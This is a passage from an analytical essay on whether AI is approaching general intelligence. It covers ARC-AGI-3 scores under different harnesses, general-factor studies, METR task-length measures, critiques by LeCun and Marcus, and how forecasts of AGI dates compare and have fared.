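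In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) defended the theory as correct unless there is a sharp break, such as AI rapidly improving itself, which he said he wasn't very worried about. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays up to August includes one on the failed attempts at open-ended AI research, but none on AI's results in forecasting contests. They have conceded that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. Their original essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified abilities and different pressures, so the essay is a weak guide to how quickly armed forces will adopt AI.

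Alexander suspects that governments would gain more from listening to forecasters at all than from getting better forecasts. He doubts that they will listen, and his own reaction to a forecast gives some reason for that doubt. He asked two AI forecasting systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement had spent heavily on. They gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they challenged his views.

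## Is this one general ability, and when do forecasters expect it?

No single AI system has done everything that developers cite as progress towards general AI. The program that beat the Stratego champion can only play Stratego. Cassi's forecasts come from a harness around several models, and about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model proved the Navier–Stokes result. But general models now do much of this work with little specialised help. GPT-5 alone diagnosed nearly as many difficult cases as it did inside Microsoft's harness, and Grok with ordinary search tools forecast about as well as Cassi's system. Nobody has yet tested one model on all of these tasks.

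### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. People solved every game, but every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1, so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%.

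On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on this test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
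|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

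Based on these four scores, the better model accounts for roughly 60% to 67% of the gain, depending on which change is counted first. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added about 55 points, and changing the harness then added another 37. In the opposite order, the harness added about 30 points and the model about 62. The split is only approximate, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, while Sol's increase here, from 7.8 to 38.3, is almost fivefold. The company may have started from a different set of games.

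Whether the harness should count as part of the AI depends on what it contains. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses built around the benchmark. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategy, which people had supplied, did not work on the second game. Preserving a model's own reasoning is more like letting a person remember what they were thinking, so it seems fair to credit the AI system with the higher score.

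Astra had never seen the games, yet it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not call this AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Do good models tend to be good at everything?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this pattern statistically as a general factor. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of a general factor, as models that did well on one test also tended to do well on others.

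The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine dozens of benchmarks into one number. Its basic formula is:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. GPT-5 has an index of 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, has 167. If skills were unrelated, one value of C per model would predict scores badly.

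A general factor doesn't have to mean that there is one underlying ability. Scores on different subjects could also rise together because developers give their best models more computing power, more data and more practice on every subject that has a popular benchmark.

The scores also show more than one pattern. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, explained 29 models' results better than a single factor did. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second pattern that he called "Claudiness", because Claude models were strong at agent tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision. The benchmarks behind all these results mostly have known answers, so they can't show whether strategic skill belongs to the same cluster. The newer models' poor results in the battery simulation suggest that it may not.

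OpenAI still expects one model to do nearly everything. Buntz reports that Brockman told an interviewer that speech, images and text are "all kind of one model" with small adjustments. Brockman also calls current models "very jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks but unable to do some basic ones. Part of his case for a single model is practical. OpenAI cut back its video generator, Sora, because maintaining two separate lines of technology is hard when computing power is scarce. That is a good business reason to build one model, but it isn't evidence that intelligence is a single general ability.

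### Five hours or 27 minutes?

Ability also varies within a single type of work. METR measures the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, METR put that length at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes for 80%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, managed shorter tasks at 50% (2 hours 42 minutes) but slightly longer ones at 80% (32 minutes), so Claude's advantage on longer tasks had not made it more reliable on short ones.

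METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. Claude's two figures imply:

odds of success = (289 ÷ task length in minutes)^0.58

For 27-minute tasks, the odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%. The curve reaches odds of 99 to 1, or 99%, only for tasks of about seven seconds. That estimate is far outside the range METR can measure, and a few faulty tasks in the test would distort it, so it shouldn't be taken literally. But the curve shows why a model that often completes half a day's work can still be hard to trust with much shorter tasks.

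The models have improved a great deal since then. By May 2026 the best one succeeded half the time on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and METR said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The gap between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters more for an adviser than for a mathematician, who can throw away failed proofs. Even at 80%, a minister who receives five confidently worded memos knows that one is probably wrong and has to find out which.

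### Is generality the wrong aim?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that developers are pursuing the wrong goal because human intelligence isn't general. They say evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking and reading faces, and that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it. An ordinary computer can easily beat him.

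They argue that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, and their case against general AI is partly mathematical. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. They also argue that a system with limited energy and computing power should do better by concentrating on a few tasks, and that training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each.

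Hassabis and Musk objected in December 2025 that an earlier version of the argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and so in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

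That answer is correct, but it only slightly weakens the developers' claim. Nearly all of the "possible problems" in the theorem are meaningless noise that nobody wants to solve. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, and the paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. It also accepts that one large model can contain specialised parts and send each question to the right one.

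Strategy is unusually hard to split among separate specialists. A government deciding whether to blockade a port needs economics, naval logistics, law and an understanding of the rival's leaders. The hardest part is combining these into one decision, and even excellent specialists in each field would not do that by working separately.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by a list of things it can do. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to measuring this, and a general model did very well on it, though the comparison counts only the actions taken in each game and not the enormous amount of training beforehand. The proposal would be hard to apply to statecraft because feedback there is so slow.

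### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote that paper, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how a situation will change. He calls large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

In one argument, LeCun compares a model's training text with what a child sees. He puts the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and received about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*.

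The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Each moment of vision is almost identical to the one before, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason well without sight. Developers now also train leading models on images and on tasks with automatic checks, not only on text.

His argument about errors is more relevant to strategy. If a model has a chance e of making a mistake at each token, its chance of writing n tokens without one is (1 − e)^n. At one error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer is flawless 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never flawless. But the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 13 million tokens each on average and still produced a proof that passed the computer check. The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, whereas agents can test their work and start again. It therefore applies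 best to work where nothing reveals the mistakes, which includes a lot of strategy.

LeCun's most recent objection is about the physical world. When Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes users who objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. Geopolitical strategy doesn't require driving, so this is mainly an objection to the word "superintelligence". LeCun's point about how much practice AI needs is more of a worry for strategy, because wars and crises provide so little.

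### Marcus and the hybrid machine

Marcus accepts more of the recent progress than LeCun does. Hours after Astra's release, he called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) and said he felt vindicated. He has argued for years that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, and Astra had invented a compact code for recording the objects and rules in the ARC games. He said the key question was how robust this ability is. He predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks and the best results where answers can be checked.

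In November he accused AI companies of hiding how much they now depend on conventional software. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites an accidental leak of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The leaked code had more than 500,000 lines and did not include the model. University researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

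Marcus is right that these products are hybrids. But lines of code don't measure how much each part contributes, and the ARC scores suggest that a better model can matter more than a better harness. The harness also does a different job from the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s, which contained a specialist's knowledge. Today's agents get that knowledge from the model.

Marcus's scepticism about larger models has held up less well. In October 2025 he still told audiences that the gains from scale had begun to shrink, citing GPT-5, and Astra followed less than a year later. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he conceded only that high company valuations had lasted longer than he expected, and still called the systems unreliable and poor at following instructions.

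Marcus has made his doubts testable through a bet. In late 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of 2027, ranging from following the plot of an unseen film to making a Nobel-level discovery. Marcus said on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. One of the tasks is converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and within days Astra had done this for the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet requires AI to do this for arbitrary proofs, so one success isn't enough.

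### What dates do forecasters give?

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, largely because they are about different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
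| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, survey of 2,778 researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, the same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

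(A Turing test is one in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by questioning both.)

The Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its experts give an 80% chance. A conditional median of 2050 therefore means roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The unconditional median would be later.

The wording of AI Impacts' questions made an even bigger difference. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' dates for the two were 69 years apart, so they clearly weren't basing both on one consistent view of the future. Their date for tasks, 2047, was also 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey only a year before.

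The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI that outperforms the best programmers in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. In November 2025, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said his own estimate was around 2030, and the group has since revised its dates. In October 2026, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV.

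The Institute's definition is the most relevant to geopolitics, because diplomats and intelligence analysts have mainly non-physical occupations. But checking it would require a ranking of diplomats, which doesn't exist. Metaculus's definitions are much easier to check, although a system could meet them without being good at strategy.

### How good have the dates been?

Early forecasters were far too optimistic. In a 1957 speech, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A program proved an open conjecture in algebra in 1996, but nothing as important as the Navier–Stokes result came until 2026. Both predictions came true, but about 30 years late or more. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would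 outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals were still training radiologists, and AI was helping them read scans.

Recent forecasters have instead tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September.

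One miss at 5% proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. If the 2.3% and 5% forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of both events happening would have been about 1 in 870. But that figure overstates the case against the forecasters, because people remember the surprises and forget the hundreds of unlikely events that never happened.

The forecasts also aren't independent. Progress in AI tends to raise many abilities at once, so anyone who underestimated it in 2022 would have been wrong on dozens of questions. Some experts therefore count the whole period as one large mistake and expect future errors to be more balanced. Others think AI is a bad fit for the method that makes superforecasters successful, which is to start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. Almost nothing similar had happened before, and extending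 the trend in computing power would have worked better.

AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, so using them doesn't remove the problem. Alexander asked the Institute's experts whether a model could be told to assume rapid AI progress and forecast from there. They said the model just gives higher numbers on every AI question, without working out what the assumption implies.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI mostly on benchmarks and mathematics, where a computer or an answer key can confirm success. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Minsky's 1970 forecast about office politics concerned work among other people, and both predicted dates that were too early. A forecaster who makes every date earlier because of Navier–Stokes may therefore be far too optimistic about diplomacy, even if they are right about the next mathematical prize.
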